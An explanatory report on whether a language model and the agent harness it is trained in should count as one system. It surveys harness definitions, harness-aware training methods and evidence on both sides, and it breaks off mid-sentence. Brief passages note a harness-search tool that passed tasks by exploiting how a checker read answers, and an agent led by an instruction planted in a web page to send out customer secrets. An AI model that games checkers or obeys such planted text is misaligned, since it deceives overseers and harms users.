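# Whether an AI Model and Its Harness Should Be Treated as One Trained System

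## Models, harnesses and how training came to include both

In an AI agent, a language model works through a task by acting, reading the result and acting again. Agents write and test software, search the web and operate other programs. At its simplest, an agent has two parts, a model and a harness. The model is a trained network, a very large set of numbers (its weights) that turns text or images into output. The harness is the software around the model. It supplies instructions and tools, keeps the history of the work, carries out the actions the model requests and stops the run. For some years engineers built the two parts separately, usually starting with the model. Developers now often train a model inside the harness that customers will use, which makes the boundary between the two less clear.

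Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts open models, explains that a bare model has no memory between calls and no loop. The model can express the intent to use a tool, but another program has to run the tool. Anthropic describes its coding product, Claude Code, as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

*What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) gives a stricter definition, which requires a harness to provide four things while the task is running: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; tools that reach an outside environment; active management of what enters and leaves the model's context; and at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions. Without the loop, only a text generator remains, and the model needs the tools to access a code repository. The definition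 excludes the "evaluation harness" of older machine-learning usage, a program that grades a system after the work is over.

Some authors distinguish between a "scaffold" and a "harness". In Hugging Face's glossary, the scaffold is what the model works from, such as its instructions, tool descriptions and the rules for parsing its replies. The harness is the layer that calls the model, handles its tool calls and ends the run. The glossary also records a broader usage, in which "harness" means everything except the model. This report uses "harness" in the broader sense and "scaffold" only where a source does.

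### One turn of a coding agent

Suppose a user asks Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The request is a small part of what reaches the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that the harness first assembles a prompt. The prompt contains general instructions, some of them written for a specific model and shipped with the harness, and definitions of the available tools, including a shell for running commands. Another message lists the folders where the agent may write and describes when it must ask permission. Any standing instructions from the user come next, followed by a note of the current directory and finally the request. Software converts all this into tokens, the integers that represent fragments of text, and these are the model's only input.

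The model responds with tokens that form either a message to the user or a request for a tool call, in this case a shell command that prints the README. The harness runs the command, appends the request and its output to the history, and queries the model again with the longer prompt. This repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call, and control then returns to the user.

Anthropic's developer documentation walks through a slightly longer case, a request to fix the failing tests in a file called auth.ts. On the first pass through the loop the model calls for the test suite, and the harness returns three failures. On the second it reads the two relevant files. On the third it edits the code and runs the tests again, which now pass. The fourth pass yields only text, so the run ends. (Anthropic's documentation for developers calls each pass a turn. Bolin uses "turn" for everything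 between the user's request and the final reply, and that is the sense of the word here.)

A run can also stop before the model sends a final message, because a developer can cap the number of passes or the money spent. Anthropic notes that a cap of two passes would have ended this run before the edit. The tests would still be failing, even though the weights would be the same. The harness can also block a tool call. The model then receives a rejection message instead of the tool's output and typically tries something else.

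On long runs, the harness also manages the model's context. Every model has a context window, a limit on the number of tokens it can handle in one call, and hundreds of tool calls can fill it. The harness usually deals with this through compaction, which replaces the older history with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in a conversation may not survive compaction, and advises users to keep lasting rules in a file that the harness inserts into every request. Several hours into a task, the model may therefore be working mostly from a summary, and the harness determines when that summary is made and what is kept outside it.

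### Scaffolding for a finished model

In 2023 it was natural to regard the harness as an accessory to the model. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveyed "post-training enhancements", techniques that improve a model after pre-training, the enormously expensive initial training on text. Its categories were tools, prompting, scaffolding, ways of choosing among several candidate answers, and better data for further training. Scaffolding meant programs that structure the model's reasoning and pass information between copies of it, such as agents.

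To compare such different enhancements, they used a common unit called the compute-equivalent gain. The gain is C′/C, where C is the computation used to train a model before the enhancement was added, and C′ is the estimated computation needed to train a model that reaches the same score without the enhancement. A gain of 5 means that the enhancement raised the score on that test as much as five times the training computation would have.

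For agents, they estimated a gain of more than 10 on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, by comparing an agent design called LATS with ordinary prompting from a few solved examples. Their table lists no one-time training for LATS, but running it took about 80 times as much computation per problem. The lack of further training fits the older picture, in which somebody finished the weights, somebody else wrote a program around them, and the program's contribution was treated as a multiplier on a known quantity.

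The category also included Toolformer, a model that researchers had fine-tuned (trained a little further) to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, at about 0.1% of its pre-training cost. Some tool use was therefore already being trained into the weights. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and could often give only lower bounds. They noted that enhancements might interact with scale, since step-by-step prompting typically helps bigger models more, but they did not try to measure this. If such interactions are large, a single multiplier for "the scaffold" would not describe its effect well across models of different sizes.

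Davidson and colleagues also argued that few organisations could afford to pre-train a leading model, but many more could add cheap enhancements to one. They therefore suggested a "safety buffer", with protective measures that start at capability levels below those that developers currently consider hazardous.

"Post-training" now usually means training that changes the weights after the first large-scale text training. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. This meaning is narrower than the 2023 sense of "post-training enhancement", which includes improvements that leave the weights unchanged, such as a better prompt.

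### Training through the harness

Post-training then began to cover functions that the harness had handled. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, calls this phase "agent-native training" and places it after a period of hand-built runtimes. For example, in November 2025 OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* described that model as the company's first "natively trained" to work across several context windows through compaction. Three months later Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, quoted Gabriel Chua of OpenAI as saying that Codex models are "trained in the presence of the harness" and that OpenAI also shapes the harness around the model. Willison had not seen anyone inside OpenAI acknowledge this before.

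Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives much more detail. Cursor, which sells a code editor with a built-in agent, started with Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and trained it further on code. It then ran reinforcement learning on coding tasks in the same harness that its customers use, with the tools connected to a shadow copy of its production servers.

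Training of this kind starts with a task and a fresh environment, such as a code repository in an isolated container. The harness builds the prompt, the current version of the model responds, and the harness executes the tool calls. This repeats until the run stops. The record of one attempt is called a rollout. The trainer, the program that will adjust the weights, collects several rollouts of the same task to compare them.

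Hugging Face's *Harbor Integration for Training LLMs with Environments*, the documentation for an open-source training library, describes a checking program that runs the task's tests once, after the rollout ends, and returns a single number as the score. Many methods then compare that score with the group's average. If a group has two rollouts, one scoring 1 and the other 0, the average is 1/2. Everything the model wrote in the first rollout gets a credit of +1/2, including any pointless steps, and everything in the second gets −1/2, including any good ones.

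The trainer then updates the weights. A rollout contains both the model's own tokens and text from tools, and the trainer has to distinguish between them. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, says the tool text must contribute exactly zero to the update. Otherwise the procedure trains the model to predict a search engine's output as though the model had chosen it.

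So only the model's tokens count. But the probability of each one depends on everything that came before it, and the harness assembled all of that. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *WHALE*, make the dependence explicit. Their method keeps only successful rollouts and adjusts the weights to raise the average, over the tokens that the model wrote, of

log p(token | task, h, everything earlier in the rollout),

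where h stands for the harness. The update leaves h alone. It makes a certain command more likely given these tool descriptions, this format for error messages and this summary of the work so far. The model may well produce the same command in a different harness, but nothing in the procedure tests for that. *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026), which describes an agent for mobile phones, calls this the harness's dual role: it shapes what the agent does now and also the experience from which the model later learns.

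Training harnesses vary in how closely they match the deployed one. Older training frameworks generally required users to write the agent's loop inside the trainer, which made complicated commercial harnesses hard to use. Hugging Face's integration still keeps the loop in the trainer. It excludes agents that run by themselves with their own model, because these would give the trainer no tokens to learn from. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the deployed harness run the task and puts the model being trained at the address the harness calls. The trainer then records a series of prompts and responses, but does not directly observe what the harness did between them.

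As a result, the way a harness manages context can distort the training signal. When a harness compacts the history or hands part of a job to a second agent, one rollout breaks into several training samples. Small mismatches in how software splits the text into tokens have the same effect. In He and colleagues' coding runs, only 36% of rollouts remained a single sample. Suppose the successful rollout in the example above breaks into three samples. A trainer that averages over samples then uses a baseline of 3/4, so success scores +1/4 and failure scores −3/4, although neither agent did anything differently. He and colleagues average over whole rollouts to prevent this, but some existing frameworks do not. With their method, the small open model Qwen3.5-9B rose from 41.8% to 56.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug fixes. These two percentages are not enough to tell how much of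 the rise is general skill and how much is familiarity with one harness.

At Cursor, the model took over the harness's job of summarizing the context when it fills up. The model writes these summaries during training, and the final reward applies to them as well as to the code. Cursor found that this consistently produced fewer errors than compaction through a separate prompt, and used far fewer tokens. The training harness still differed from the product, because Cursor deliberately made some tools stricter about their inputs during training and removed others.

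### A notation for the pair, and the dispute

Put a particular model in a particular harness, give it a task, and some rollouts are likely while others are not. That pattern of behaviour is π(θ, h), where θ stands for the weights and h for the harness. Now run the pair on many tasks, score each rollout and take the average. The long-run value of that average is J(θ, h), the pair's expected score. In Kim and colleagues' formulation, from which this notation comes,

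J(θ, h) = E[R(x, τ)],

where x is a task drawn from some collection, τ is a rollout that π(θ, h) produces on it, R is a score between 0 and 1, and E denotes the average.

J depends on both the model and the harness, so scoring the model alone requires choosing a harness or a set of harnesses to average over. The choice can matter a good deal. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a benchmark of software problems in several programming languages, Composer 2 scored 73.7% in Cursor's harness. Kimi K2.5, the model from which Cursor started, scored 65.1% in the same harness, but Moonshot reported 73.0% for it. Cursor's training therefore added either 8.6 points or 0.7, depending on which set-up is used to score the base model.

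In the 2023 picture, the weights θ were trained first, and engineers then looked for a good harness h. Training through a harness holds h fixed and searches for a good θ, so the resulting weights depend on the harness. (Some recent methods, including WHALE, alternate between the two searches.) De Macedo describes a harness as engineering around the model and not a modification of it. That is accurate when the harness is in use, since running Claude Code or Codex doesn't change the weights. It is harder to defend for the months before release, when the harness supplied the context for every token that the trainer rewarded. A harness that helped shape the weights may not be just something engineers add to a finished model.

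One view is that the proper unit is the model and its harness together, as a single trained system. *Co-Harness* (2026) treats the harness as a learnable part of post-training. Another view is that the model remains the proper unit, because its weights are a separate object that developers can train and run in many harnesses. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, offers a harness in which the model is a replaceable plugin. A third view is that no single unit is right for every purpose, and that people choosing a coding product, testing a model for dangerous abilities or drafting a statute may each need to draw the boundary in a different place.

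## The case for treating the pair as one trained system

On this view, a developer who trains a model inside its harness has built one system, and the weights are just the part that is easiest to copy. Defenders can point to the conditions under which the weights were trained, to functions that engineers move between code and weights, and to training methods that tune both parts for one score.

### Weights fitted to a harness

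Training through a harness rewards tokens only in the contexts that the harness produces, so it does nothing to keep the model's behaviour sensible in other contexts. The model may still behave sensibly there, because pre-training covered a very wide range of text, but this needs to be tested. There is no neutral condition for the test, because removing one harness means replacing it with another, even if the replacement is only a short loop with a command line.

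*Harness-Zero* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) comes close to isolating this effect. The researchers fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on records of a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attempting 500 chemistry problems that ask which starting chemicals would react to give a certain product. They then tested the small model in a plain harness whose only tool was a command line. When GPT-5.6 Sol had worked in the same plain harness, the small model's score stayed at 12%. When GPT-5.6 Sol had worked in a specialised harness with extra tools, it solved more of the training problems (62% against 52%), but the small model's score fell to 3%. The small model kept calling tools that the plain harness did not have, and many of its attempts ran out of turns.

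The test set had only 100 problems, and the small model learned by copying another model's work rather than by reinforcement learning. Still, the teacher and the problems were the same in both cases, and the more successful demonstrations produced the worse agent. Commercial developers deliberately fit their models to particular running conditions. OpenAI, for example, says it trains and deploys its models with compaction and with retained reasoning, which keeps a model's private reasoning available to it on later turns.

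### Functions that move between code and weights

An agent has to keep track of what it has done, plan its next step and check its answer before it stops. Engineers can write code for each of these jobs or train the model to do them. Cursor trained its model to write context summaries. If a job can move between code and the model without changing the agent's behavior much, the line between model and harness may only reflect where the developer happened to implement the job.

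Ye and colleagues tried such a move on a larger scale. They first had a coding agent improve a harness for each of three kinds of task: editing spreadsheets, operating simulated apps, and the chemistry problems. The improved harnesses contained new tools, written advice, notes from past attempts and code that blocked certain mistakes. Qwen3.5-9B then attempted the training tasks in the plain harness, with GPT-5.6 Sol as its reviewer. Before each action ran, the reviewer compared it with the guidance from the improved harness, then either let it through or substituted the smallest correction that the plain harness could execute. If the small model sent a message ending a spreadsheet task too early, for instance, the reviewer could replace it with a command to check the file. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned the small model on the corrected rollouts, then removed both the reviewer and the improved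 harness.

After fine-tuning, the model's average success in the plain harness rose from 23.3% to 44.3%, compared with 41.7% for the original model in the improved harnesses. Ye and colleagues also identified 28 habits, such as inspecting a spreadsheet before editing it. For each habit, they found tasks on which the original model showed it only in the improved harness. On those tasks, the fine-tuned model showed the habit without that harness 82.3% of the time, averaged over the 28 habits.

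The chemistry results suggest that the small model learned from the harness's guidance, not just from a better model. It finished at 11% when GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed without guidance from the improved harness, 15% when the reviewer had the correct answers, and 30% when the reviewer had the harness's guidance. The 30% is still below the 38% that the original model scored with the improved harness attached. The improved chemistry harness included knowledge about reactions and a program for validating molecules, which were harder to transfer to the small model than working habits.

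In *Training with Harnesses*, Zhao, Ma and Zhang (2026) used no stronger model. In one task, predicting the criminal charge from a case description, the harness had Qwen3-8B draft an answer, retrieve similar labelled cases and reconsider. During training, the model answered each question directly, and the researchers moved its token probabilities towards those of a frozen copy that could also see the material the harness had gathered. Before training, the model scored 55.3 without the harness and 60.2 with it. After training, it scored 69.5 without the harness and 68.4 with it. On a second task, classifying chemical reactions, putting the harness back lowered the trained model's score by about 7 points. But ordinary reinforcement learning did almost as well on that task (90.0% against 90.8%), so little of the gain there depended on learning from the harness.

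Other methods gradually remove the harness or rewrite the training data. In *Harness Annealing*, Yang, Chai and Wen (2026) defined four harnesses for answering questions about code repositories. The leanest offered only tools, and the others successively added a record of progress, a fixed workflow and a check on the draft answer. They trained models first on demonstrations from the fullest harness, then introduced demonstrations from the leaner ones in stages. With tools alone, some of the trained models scored close to what the starting model had scored with the fullest harness. Continuing to the last stage did not reliably help. *EvoIn* (2026) describes a related method in which an agent improves the harness, rewrites the rollouts so they no longer depend on the improvements, and trains the model to reproduce the procedure in the original harness.

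Training cannot move every function of a harness into the model. A model can learn when to search the web, but its weights cannot contain tomorrow's results, so Zhao and colleagues exclude live access to the outside world from what their method can absorb. Ye and colleagues say that their trained model still needs a harness, though a simpler one, and that their method does not readily capture context management. There may also be a computational limit. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) argues that a model that can carry out each step of a harness may still be unable to represent the whole computation the harness builds from those steps. In its experiments on modular arithmetic, however, training a model to reason at greater length closed the gap and eventually reversed it.

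The evidence from absorption therefore supports the one-system view only in part. It makes the boundary between model and harness seem provisional for planning, checking and record-keeping, but quite firm for tools and permissions. It is also awkward for that view because Ye and colleagues moved habits into the weights so that the model could do without the specialised harness. When a method like theirs works, the model depends less on any particular harness.

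### WHALE: one objective, two updates

The most direct argument for a single system is that one training procedure can improve both parts against one measure. WHALE, the method of Kim and colleagues, looks for the pair that maximises J(θ, h), the expected score of weights θ in harness h. Searching over all pairs at once is impractical. A small change to the weights takes a fraction of a second to compute, while a change to the harness is a new piece of code that someone has to write and try out on many tasks. WHALE therefore improves one part while the other stays fixed, then swaps:

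θₖ₊₁ = the result of training θₖ in harness hₖ

hₖ₊₁ = the result of searching for a better harness than hₖ, with the model at θₖ₊₁

In the weight phase, the current model attempts each task in a batch eight times, and the trainer fine-tunes the model on the attempts that a checking program accepts. A task provides no training data if all eight attempts fail. The trainer then discards these attempts and collects new ones from the updated model.

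The harness phase uses Meta-Harness, a search method that Lee and colleagues published earlier in 2026. A coding agent, Claude Opus 4.7, can read an archive of earlier harnesses' code, scores and run logs. It writes three new harnesses. Each runs once on each of 256 training tasks, for a total of 768 rollouts, and then joins the archive. The highest-scoring harness in the archive is accepted, and the agent may build on any archived harness in the next round. It can rewrite the instructions, the format of tool inputs and outputs, the feedback after a tool call and the rules for stopping. It cannot change the tasks, the reference answers or the checking program, and in chess it may not write a harness that finds moves by itself.

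In each cycle of the main experiments, Kim and colleagues trained the weights for 0.6 of a pass through the training tasks, then ran six rounds of harness search. They used Qwen3.5-2B, a model with about two billion parameters, for questions that require searching Wikipedia and for competition mathematics with a Python interpreter, and the 4B version for chess puzzles.

One of the search questions asks where Octavie Coudreau's husband was born. The starting harness allowed the model two turns and returned one short passage per search. The model found the husband's name in its first search and used its last turn on the second, so the rollout ended without an answer. The original pair failed this question in all eight attempts. The harness that WHALE found allowed four turns, listed the titles already retrieved, and included an instruction to look for something new. With that harness and the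 retrained weights, the agent answered correctly all eight times.

The scores below are percentages of correct attempts on test tasks, averaged over eight attempts at each.

| What Kim and colleagues optimised | Search questions | Mathematics | Chess puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness only | 38.29 | 0.42 | 19.82 |
| Weights only | 38.27 | 15.42 | 22.17 |
| Weights and prompts, alternating | 35.34 | 17.92 | 25.68 |
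| Weights first, then harness | 43.02 | 15.63 | not tested |
| Weights and harness, alternating (WHALE) | 48.34 | 24.79 | 29.83 |

WHALE beat methods that optimised only one part by 7.67 to 24.38 percentage points, and beat tuning the weights and prompts by 4.15 to 13.00 points. The second comparison used the same schedule and update methods, so it suggests that the rest of the harness code, such as retrieval settings and stopping rules, contributes a good deal. WHALE also beat the sequential method by 5.32 points on search questions and 9.16 points in mathematics.

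On the search questions, the two kinds of update fixed different weaknesses. Harness search raised the share of rollouts that retrieved a document containing the answer from 26.88% to 60.61%, while weight training improved it only modestly. But when such a document was retrieved, the agent with trained weights answered correctly up to 79.93% of the time, compared with 57.28% for the agent with only an improved harness. Weight training brought compliance with the required answer format to 97.07% and harness search brought it to 99.98%, so formatting is another function that either the model or the harness can perform.

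### Why harness search failed at mathematics

After sixty rounds of harness search in mathematics, the agent solved 0.42% of the problems. The base model wrote too much, and 95.83% of its responses were cut off at the 8,192-token limit, usually before any final answer that the checker could read. On one problem it wrote about 20,000 characters of prose without calling the Python interpreter. The coding agent tried remedies such as capping response length, limiting turns and adding a step to recover a final answer, but none of them made the model reason more briefly. The search also had little to guide it, because it relies on differences in score and almost every candidate scored close to zero.

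Weight training could reduce truncation because the few successful rollouts had finished before being cut off, so fine-tuning on them made shorter reasoning more likely. Weight training alone eventually lowered the share of truncated responses to 30.83%. In WHALE, a small amount of weight training was enough to make harness search productive. After the first weight phase, 4,608 rollouts of harness search raised the share of responses with a readable final answer by 3.55 percentage points, from 0.83% to 4.38%. With the original weights, ten times as many rollouts had raised it by 0.63 points.

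This is the study's best evidence for saying that the model and harness learn as a pair. Someone who tested harness search only on the original model would have concluded that the harness hardly mattered for mathematics, but that was no longer true after a short training run. Kim and colleagues recommend that developers treat the model and harness as "one jointly trained system".

They also suggest that the sequential method is weak because a long period of weight training adapts the model closely to the starting harness, which the later search then replaces. With shorter phases, each part has less time to adapt to a version of the other that is about to change. The best fixed schedule in both domains they examined paired only 0.2 of a pass of weight training with six rounds of harness search, and reached 50.09% on search questions and 28.33% in mathematics. The two settings also interacted.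 In mathematics, extending the weight phase from 0.2 to 0.6 of a pass helped slightly when two rounds of search followed it, but lowered the score by 3.54 points when six did.

These figures should be discounted somewhat. Kim and colleagues chose the best point of each run by its score on the test set, which inflates the scores of all the methods. The mathematics test has only 60 problems, so the 9.16-point advantage over the sequential method is a difference of between five and six problems. Claude Opus 4.7, a far more capable model than the one being trained, wrote every new harness, and the rollout counts don't include its computation. The sequential method also struggled in mathematics partly because of overfitting. Its harness search kept improving results on the 256 training tasks but added only 0.21 points on the test.

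### Similar gains, and fits that break

Other groups have found similar gains with different methods. *VACE* (Qi, He and colleagues, 2026) alternates reinforcement learning with harness revisions, but accepts a revision only if it raises the updated model's score on separate validation tasks. With Qwen3.5-9B, it scored 6.43 points higher than weight training alone on questions about office documents and 9.09 points higher on business workflows. *Co-Harness* reports an average gain of 20.4 points in competition mathematics over an evolved harness with untrained weights. But its main comparison does not include training the weights in a fixed harness, so the figure does not show how much the joint procedure added to ordinary fine-tuning.

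*HarnessX* (2026), by the Darwin Agent Team, explains such gains through two ceilings. The frozen model's abilities eventually limit what a better harness can achieve, and a fixed harness limits a better model by never using its new abilities. Training Qwen3.5-9B while its harness evolved raised peak success by an average of 4.7 points over evolving the harness alone. The team measured this on the same tasks it used to evolve the harness, so the result does not show that the gain would carry over to new ones.

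In the HarnessX experiments, the evolving harness also developed faults familiar from reinforcement learning, which is a less obvious reason to regard it as trained. In one run, a new tool raised success on research questions from 74.8% to 79.6%, but some of the newly solved tasks passed because the tool exploited regularities in how the checker read answers. In another, the search kept adding reminders to a customer-service agent's instructions until the sixth clashed with earlier ones and compliance dropped by 14 points. The model's weights did not change in either case, so the overfitting and reward hacking came from changes to the harness.

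*CoHARL* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) trains one set of weights on rollouts from up to eight harnesses at once. During training, a separate model writes new versions of the harnesses, and a scheduler distributes tasks among them. Successful and failed attempts are compared only within the same task and harness, so the model gets no credit for being assigned an easier harness. The resulting agent, built on a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, resolved 27.6% of 110 recent software problems, compared with 21.2% for harness search alone and 20.3% for weight training alone. With the same training budget, the method also beat both a single harness search before training and alternating between search and training with one active harness.

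If a model and its harness are fitted to each other, changing one carelessly should hurt performance, and two studies found that it did. In *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models*, Yu, Bi and colleagues (2026) evolved harnesses around a Qwen coding model for seven office and software tasks, which raised its average success from 29.2% to 78.0%. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 93.6% in the same harnesses. They then fine-tuned the Qwen model on Gemini's successful rollouts, which lowered its average from 78.0% to 63.1%, with losses on all seven tasks. The same recipe in the original harness had raised the model's average from 29.2% to 35.5%.

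The weaker model did learn from its teacher to use the harness's instructions for multi-step calculations more often, in 76.1% of rollouts, up from 30.8%. But it became worse at finishing tasks. On one payroll task, the harness told the agent to compute the figures, check the output once and stop, and the original model did so in 14 to 20 steps. After imitation training, the model produced the right figures but then viewed the same output 29 times and had not submitted an answer after 78 steps. Yu and colleagues conclude that the model had copied a style of planning that it could not carry through and that no longer suited a harness built around its old habits. They then had the expert rewrite only the step at which each of the weaker model's own attempts went wrong. Training on these corrections raised the model's score only slightly, from 78.0% to 79.7%, but avoided the damage caused by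 imitation training.

In *JoMoHa*, Wu, Lan and colleagues (2026) observed a model and its harness become mismatched during training. They alternated long phases of reinforcement learning between two models, one that carries out household tasks in a text-based simulator and one that writes the first model's harness. Success rose from 83.0% to 90.5%, then fell to 31.5% over three further stages. To find out why, they tested one harness from the middle of the run, unchanged, with earlier and later weights of the task model. The harness reduced success by 4 points with the earlier weights and by 17 with the later ones.

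One task was to clean a sponge and put it on a cart. The harness contained a bug: it looked up the agent's last action under the wrong name, so its records did not show that the cleaning was done. The earlier model completed the task in 14 turns regardless. The later model also needed only 14 turns without the harness, but with it the outdated guidance kept sending the model back to clean the sponge until it ran out of turns. The same defect in the code was harmless with one set of weights and decisive with another. (The harness does not explain the whole collapse. Without it, the later model still succeeded on only 48.0% of tasks, compared with 82.5% for the earlier one.)

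Joint optimisation helps only when the procedure keeps the model and harness suited to each other. Wu and colleagues' remedy was to train both models on the result of each shared attempt, with several mechanisms to keep them coordinated, which reached 97.0%. Joint training without those mechanisms reached 88.5%, a point below training the weights alone. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, 17 of 44 proposed harness revisions lowered the updated model's validation score.

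### Does tuning two parts together make them one?

Critics of the one-system view can argue that the experiments show a model and its harness are coupled, but that coupled parts are still separate parts, just as a key cut to fit a lock is still a separate object from the lock.

The size of the gains does not settle the matter either. Imagine an agent whose harness finds the right document with probability b(h), and whose model then reads it correctly with probability a(θ). Its expected score is

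J(θ, h) = a(θ) × b(h).

If both probabilities start at 0.5, the agent scores 0.25. Raising either to 0.8 gives 0.40, and raising both gives 0.64. Optimising both parts therefore beats optimising one by 0.24, even though the best harness is the same for every model and separate teams could build the two parts without coordinating. WHALE's advantage of 7.67 to 24.38 points over single-part methods is compatible with this kind of independence.

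In such a world, though, the order of optimisation should not matter much, and a training recipe that helps in one harness should not harm performance in another. The deficit of WHALE's sequential method and the reversal that Yu and colleagues found are therefore better evidence of real dependence, but neither is conclusive. Overfitting explains some of the deficit, and in their own version of the comparison on office documents, Qi and colleagues got 40.67% both from alternating without a validation check and from optimising the harness first. The reversal came from using a training recipe in two harnesses, which produced different weights in each, rather than from testing one set of weights in both.

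Some results suggest that the model and harness are separable. The harnesses that Yu and colleagues evolved around Qwen also raised Gemini's score from 84.4% to 93.6%, although nobody had adapted them to Gemini. Wu and colleagues swapped saved harnesses and models from their successful run. The earlier and later harnesses both raised the earlier model's score from 90.0% to 95.0%, and the later harness did better than the earlier one with the later model. One would expect the later harness to do at least as well with both models if harnesses could improve independently of the models they are paired with. Even HarnessX, which trains the two together, defines an agent as a harness configuration bound to a model and calls them "both independently substitutable".

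It is unclear how widely these findings apply. The trained models had between 2 and 35 billion parameters, and the tasks were limited to household chores in a simulator, competition problems, and particular kinds of office work. Small models may need a closely fitted harness because they work poorly with an unfamiliar one. In the household simulator, harness evolution without any training added 44.0 points for Qwen3.5-9B but only 11.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which started much higher. This pattern was not uniform across benchmarks. None of these studies updated the weights of a leading commercial model, so the evidence leaves open how closely such a model depends on the harness that shaped it.

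Defenders of the one-system view can reply that neither the weights nor the harness can be evaluated alone, regardless of the size of the effects. The best weights are the ones that maximise J(θ, h), which has no value without a specified h. Finding the best harness likewise requires a θ. Even a(θ) in the imaginary example assumes that something has given the model the document in a form it can read.

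That is correct. A model needs some harness to have a score, but it does not follow that it needs the one it trained in. One can define the best weights for a collection of harnesses by averaging J(θ, h) over them, which is roughly what Chen and colleagues do when they spread one model's training across a changing population of harnesses. The average still depends on which harnesses are included and how often each appears, so the best weights are still defined relative to harnesses, and how to divide the credit for a score remains a further problem. But weights that serve a whole population are not half of any particular pair, and the case for calling a model half of a pair is much stronger when its developer trained it in a single fixed harness.

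## The case for keeping the model as the unit

A developer can copy a model's weights, sell access to them, and load them into programs written after training ended. People who treat the model as the unit accept that it needs some harness to act, but deny that any particular harness belongs to it. In *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems*, the AI engineer and blogger leehanchung compares the model to a computer's processor and the harness to its operating system. Manufacturers design and sell processors separately from operating systems, although a processor is of little use without one.

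### Weights that travel between harnesses

Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an interface that takes a prompt and returns tokens. Others publish the weights for download. Either way, the customer can write the harness, and the developer may never see it. In *Local Open-Weight LLMs in Coding Harnesses*, Raschka ran downloaded models in Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI build around their own models, and found that some with about 30 billion parameters could solve challenging problems.

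Cursor took the weights that Moonshot had published as Kimi K2.5 and trained them for a harness that Moonshot had not built. The research behind the one-system view also relied on the freedom to choose a harness for an existing model. He and colleagues, Ye and colleagues, and Qi and colleagues all started from Qwen3.5-9B and ran it in different harnesses. If model-harness pairs were the only real units, it would be hard to say what the three groups had in common at the start.

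*A Visual Guide to Agent Harnesses* (Grootendorst, 2026) describes the same language model inside four open-source harnesses as "four completely different agents". One harness, Pi, is minimal, while another, Hermes, feeds the skills it acquires back into its memory. Supporters of the one-system view could quote this remark, but it also depends on a single model being able to run in all four harnesses.

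Harnesses are also much easier to change. An engineer can rewrite an instruction or a compaction rule in an afternoon and ship it with the weights untouched. Sometimes the agent does the rewriting. leehanchung describes a browser harness of about 600 lines that includes a file of helper functions the agent may edit. If the agent needs to upload a file and finds no function for it, it writes one and carries on. If the pair were the unit, this agent would turn into a different system halfway through a task. A defender of the one-system view can answer that a system may survive small repairs, but then has to say which repairs are small. For weights there is a simpler test, since two files are either identical or they are not. (The test has soft edges too, because people who run models at home often use compressed copies.)

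leehanchung adds an argument about time. Much harness code compensates for something that current models do badly, and engineers delete it when the models improve. Lance Martin's research agent, for example, began in 2024 as a fixed workflow, because models could not reliably call tools in a loop. Parallel workers each wrote one section of a report. Martin kept the parallel writing after models had learned to use tools, got disjointed reports, and improved the system by moving all the writing into one final step. On this account the harness is temporary structure around something more lasting. But models do not last long either, and Codex has outlived several of the models that ran in it. That the two have separate lifetimes is a reason to keep them apart in one's accounting. It is not much of a reason to put the model first.

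### Different harnesses for training and production

The harness in a finished product serves purposes that have no role in training. It restricts the agent to permitted tools, requires approval before risky actions, keeps an audit log and lets someone stop the run. The user or the user's employer sets many of these limits. Without training anything, one company may give an agent read-only access to its files while another lets an agent with the same weights edit its files.

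For leehanchung, this is a reason to build separate harnesses for training and production. During training the model needs room to explore, because it can learn only from actions it can try. Failures are useful at this stage, and the environment should be easy to copy and reset. In production, failures cost money or expose data, so the harness should deny whatever it does not explicitly allow. A team that trains a model inside its production restrictions may get a model that depends on them. If the harness retries every failed tool call, the model never learns to recover from an error, and if the harness always ends the run, the model never learns when to stop. If a team instead ships its open-ended training harness, an agent that reads a malicious instruction planted in a web page could send out the customer's secrets, because no control prevents it.

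*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a Xiaomi model, gives a more practical reason for the separation. Production harnesses surround the agent's loop with engineering safeguards, long workflows and many instructions, which makes them a poor fit for reinforcement learning. Xiaomi therefore trains the model in "mini-harnesses", which all start from one minimal loop with a system prompt, tools and context management.

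Other developers do the reverse. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a pair of coding models, the harness that runs the reinforcement learning is the one customers use, down to the tool interface and the message format. Any change to the product is then also a change to the conditions of training. And leehanchung, despite recommending two harnesses, explains the advantage of native harnesses much as a defender of the one-system view would: a model in a third-party harness is acting through an interface that its training never covered. (The advantage is not universal. leehanchung cites a benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Letta Code, a harness built around long-term memory, than in Claude Code.)

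These positions conflict less if one separates two kinds of harness code, interface and control. The model reads the interface, which includes tool names, the format of error messages and the way summaries look, so a mismatch between training and use can hurt. Control code covers such things as spending limits, logging and restricted credentials, and much of it never reaches the model. The argument for separate harnesses is convincing for control code but weak for the interface. Even control code sometimes affects what the model reads, since a blocked tool call comes back as text, and a model that has never met a refusal may respond badly. Some teams include such controls in training. The journalist 林 (2026) reported in *Hugging Face推微調技術 開源模型解題率飆破六成* that Hugging Face used a plug-in that blocked harmful tool calls while its models trained.

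### How one model trains in many harnesses

So far the argument concerns how people distribute and use models. The main technical argument is that a developer can train a model in many harnesses at once, and that the skills it acquires may not depend on any of them. Training then raises an average,

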